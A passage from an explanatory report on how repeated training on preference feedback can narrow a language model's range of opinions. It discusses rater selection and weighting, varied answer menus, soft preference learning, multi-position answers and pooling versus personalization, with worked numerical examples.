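| Equal amounts of all ten classes | 50% | 41,000 | 5.9% |
| Designed mix | 33% | 44,043 | 8.4% |
| Equal amounts of all ten classes | 80% | 65,600 | 9.7% |

The smaller uniform set missed the target for all four protected classes. The designed mix met it, and cost 7% more than the smaller set and a third less than the larger uniform set.

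The costs also show that the program saved money by including no real photographs of birds, cats, deer or dogs, which the researchers had not listed for protection. Eight percent of 5,000 is 400, and 400 photographs from each protected class cost 44,000 units. The other 43 units bought 43 of the cheapest photographs. This met the researchers' requirements, but a developer who protected four known positions on city traffic this way might let a fifth disappear.

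This was a single run of each setting on a small image generator, far outside the range of the paper's mathematical guarantee. Opinions add another difficulty, because somebody must list the positions and set the minimum for each. If 2% of residents want a car-free centre, a minimum of 8% would make that view at least four times as common in the model's answers as it is among residents. Whoever sets these numbers has considerable influence over what the chatbot treats as a normal opinion.

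### When reference data go out of date

Adding old reference data to prevent narrowing can instead cause it, by suppressing a view that is becoming more popular. Suppose 2% of residents supported a car-free centre when a developer collected its reference data, and 10% would support it now without any influence from a chatbot. Half of each round's training data is the old collection, and the other half is new text by people who take their position from the model 20% of the time. Under the imitation equation, the model settles at 5.6% support, compared with 10% without the old data.

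Developers can avoid this by collecting new reference data from uninfluenced writers, but these writers must be paid and become harder to find as more people use chatbots. For a dataset described below, Meta's researchers paid people $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. At those rates, if writing an opinion takes ten minutes, 1,000 opinions on one question would cost roughly $4,700 to $15,000. A view held by 1% of people would appear in about ten of them. Covering 1,000 questions would cost at least $4.7 million per round, and some of the paid writers might still consult a chatbot.

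Old surveys, such as those that Skobelev and colleagues used, are a cheaper source. The same researchers' work on computer programs gives a reason not to simply maximize variety. Before training on human solutions, two of the four models wrote more varied programs than people did, and training made their programs less varied. Measuring variety also doesn't show which views a model holds, since a model that reversed the public's 60/40 split would have the same variety.

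### Choosing raters

Recruiting raters who rarely use chatbots could change what raters reward, which better text does not do. Suppose 80% of raters have used the model and its influence on them, λ, is 0.3. Its average influence over all raters is then 0.24. Reducing users to 40% of raters would cut that to 0.12. But people who avoid chatbots may differ from everyone else, so this can replace one skew with another.

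Developers can correct a known skew by weighting raters' responses. Suppose people who want to lift every traffic restriction make up 10% of the public but only 20 of 1,000 raters. Giving each of them a weight of 5, and everyone else about 0.92, restores the right proportions. But weighting reduces precision. The weighted panel is only about as informative as 754 unweighted raters, and one eccentric member of the group of 20 counts for 5% of the group's view. Recruiting 100 such people in advance, known as stratified recruitment, avoids that problem but requires asking raters about their politics and deciding which viewpoints deserve a quota. Even with a perfectly representative panel, common training settings would turn a 60/40 split among raters into a 98/2 split in the model's output.

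Another option is to ask raters for their own opinion before showing them any answers. This should prevent the strongest effect in the exposure experiments, which came from showing annotators GPT-4's labels first. It also lets people introduce positions that no model has mentioned. It would not remove the influence of earlier exposure, which shifted even people's first answers in the face-judging experiment. Writing an opinion also takes raters longer than selecting an existing answer.

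Some raters may be dishonest. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, study a loop in which a rival company pays people to pick answers that real users dislike. They show that adding real data is not enough of a defense when the hostile choices run against users' preferences. In their equations, a hostile rater is just someone who chooses by a different score, which describes a sincere member of a minority equally well. A developer who dropped raters for often disagreeing with the rest would therefore probably remove sincere minority raters along with hostile ones.

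### Deliberately varied answers

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) measured how often the answers offered to raters leave out values that people hold. They asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose among answers written to reflect different values. Preferences varied widely within every country, but the answers of 21 language models did not. In English, the models' answers matched only 41% of people's preference scores, and nearly all leaned toward secular values and self-expression over tradition and security.

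Developers usually create a menu by sampling several answers independently. On average, only 15% of menus of four made this way included an answer with traditional values, and 30% included one that stressed economic and physical security. Making the sampling more random did not reliably raise these figures, but asking one model to write all four answers together and telling it to represent diverse values raised them to 60% and 53%.

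The researchers then tested whether models could learn each set of values from the resulting choices. An AI judge stood in for raters who consistently favored one set. Fine-tuning on choices between independently sampled answers barely changed the models, even when the answers came from 21 different models. When the choices were between varied answers from a single model, the judge preferred the fine-tuned version to the original about 70% to 90% of the time. The tested models were large for this field, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, but the same judge labeled the data and scored the results, and the tests covered only one round of training.

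The researchers used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts, so developers can see how people's opinions differ on a question instead of seeing only one person's choice.

The menu of answers can determine whether a minority view survives many rounds of retraining. Suppose 10% of users hold such a view, everyone picks an answer from their own side when one is available, and the next model copies the picks. When the menus were random samples of ten answers, the view eventually disappeared. If every menu includes at least one answer from each side, the minority makes 10% of the picks in every round, so its share stays at 10%.

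This works only for positions the model can generate. Even with the special instruction, 40% of menus lacked a traditional answer, and a local proposal the model has never encountered will not appear on any menu. Varied menus also give a reward model better information about the minority, but training may not use it, and the reward model can still favor the majority.

### Training that keeps minorities in proportion

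The usual penalty for moving away from the starting model does two jobs at once. It keeps the answers close to what that model would have written, and it rewards variety. Slocum and colleagues separate these in a method called soft preference learning. If a is the weight on variety, w is the weight on staying close to the starting model and a share p of raters prefers the first of two answers, then

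final odds = (starting odds)^(w/a) × (p / (1 − p))^(1/a)

Setting a equal to w gives ordinary training. Setting a to 1 gives each answer about the share it has among raters, apart from a small pull toward the starting model.

Slocum and colleagues tested one round, but the formula can also be used to estimate what would happen over many. The table assumes that 60% of raters always prefer the majority's answer, that w is 0.1, and that each round starts from the previous model.

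| Weight on variety, a | Majority's share after 1 round | After 2 rounds | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (ordinary training) | 98.3% | 99.97% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 95% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 73% | 73% |
| 1 | 60% | 61% | 61% |

Under ordinary training, each round adds the full effect of the raters' preference to the effects of previous rounds. When a is larger than w, part of the previous effect fades each round, so the process settles. It settles at a good place only if the raters themselves are not drifting. If they respond to the model by reinforcement with a β of 0.5, even a = 1 leads to 73%.

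In experiments with a seven-billion-parameter model, soft preference learning gave a better trade-off between variety and quality than raising the sampling temperature, on all nine combinations of measures. When the model had 128 tries at the hardest grade-school math problems, soft preference learning beat ordinary training by 10% because the model explored more approaches. Ordinary training did best on easy and medium problems. Quality also fell at high settings, and the best results came from settings between ordinary training and full proportionality.

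A proportional model preserves raters' mistakes along with their minority opinions. If 20% of raters choose the wrong answer to a factual question, the model gives that answer 20% of the time, whereas ordinary training would almost eliminate it. A developer could use different settings for facts and values, but would then have to decide which questions are factual, and people disagree about that.

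Halpern and colleagues describe a requirement that adding a near-copy of one answer should barely change the scores of the others. A training method that met this requirement would stop a model from gaining support for a view by paraphrasing it. They also discuss methods that learn from comparisons without reducing them to one score per answer. Slocum and colleagues say some of these methods can produce proportional results but need complicated training with several interacting agents.

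The correction by Gauthier and colleagues addresses the reward model's errors, so it would not by itself stop majority amplification. The exact version would take too much computation for a large model, so they approximated it and tested the approximation on a one-billion-parameter model.

### Answers that present several positions

A chatbot can also describe the main positions on a question instead of arguing for one. Experiments on online discussions offer some support for this, since a bot that raised missing arguments widened the range people discussed. The effect on opinions depends on how the chatbot presents the positions and how people respond. In the earlier example, the population is split 60/30/10 and λ or β equals 0.2. If the chatbot gives all three positions equal weight, the split stays the same when people respond by reinforcement, but it becomes more even when they respond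 by imitation, and the rarest position rises to about 15%. If the chatbot presents the positions in proportion to their popularity, imitation changes nothing, but reinforcement cuts the rarest position to about 8%. A developer therefore needs to know how people respond to choose the format that leaves the split unchanged.

Equal treatment is plainly wrong for some questions. An answer that gave equal space to the belief that antibiotics cure colds would be worse than a one-sided answer. Equal treatment can also leave views out, because a chatbot that always gives the same overview of five positions omits any others.

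### Pooling or personalization?

In experiments by Törnberg and colleagues, pooling feedback from all users made separately trained models much more alike. Pooling helps if the main danger is division between groups, but it can strengthen a single norm. Personalization protects groups from that norm but can deepen the division between them. The severity of this trade-off depends heavily on the training method.

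Suppose 60% of a city's residents have no car. Of these, 70% support a charge on cars, compared with 30% of car owners, so overall support is 54%. The table shows how often a chatbot that started out arguing for and against the charge equally often would argue for it after one round of preference training. Each cell gives the figure for residents without cars first, then the figure for car owners.

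| Source of ratings | Ordinary training, w = 0.1 | Proportional training |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 83% and 83% | 54% and 54% |
| Half from everyone, half from the user's own group | 99% and 4% | 62% and 42% |
| The user's own group | 99.98% and 0.02% | 70% and 30% |

With ordinary training, pooling turns a slim majority into a strong consensus. Separate models produce answers split 60/40 across the city, but hardly anyone reads the opposing view. The 30% of people in each group who disagree with their neighbours are served worst, because their own chatbot's answers contradict their view almost every time. Partial pooling barely helps, since training amplifies a 62% majority nearly as much as a 70% one. With proportional training, the choice of ratings makes a moderate difference and no view comes close to disappearing.

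Both approaches also have practical drawbacks. Pooling across companies would require competitors to share their users' feedback. Personalization needs many ratings from each person. The typical Community Alignment rater completed 26 conversations, and few chatbot users are likely to rate that many answers on contested questions. With less data, a personal model would have to guess a user's other opinions from those of people who seem similar, which would again favor the majority view, this time within the user's group.
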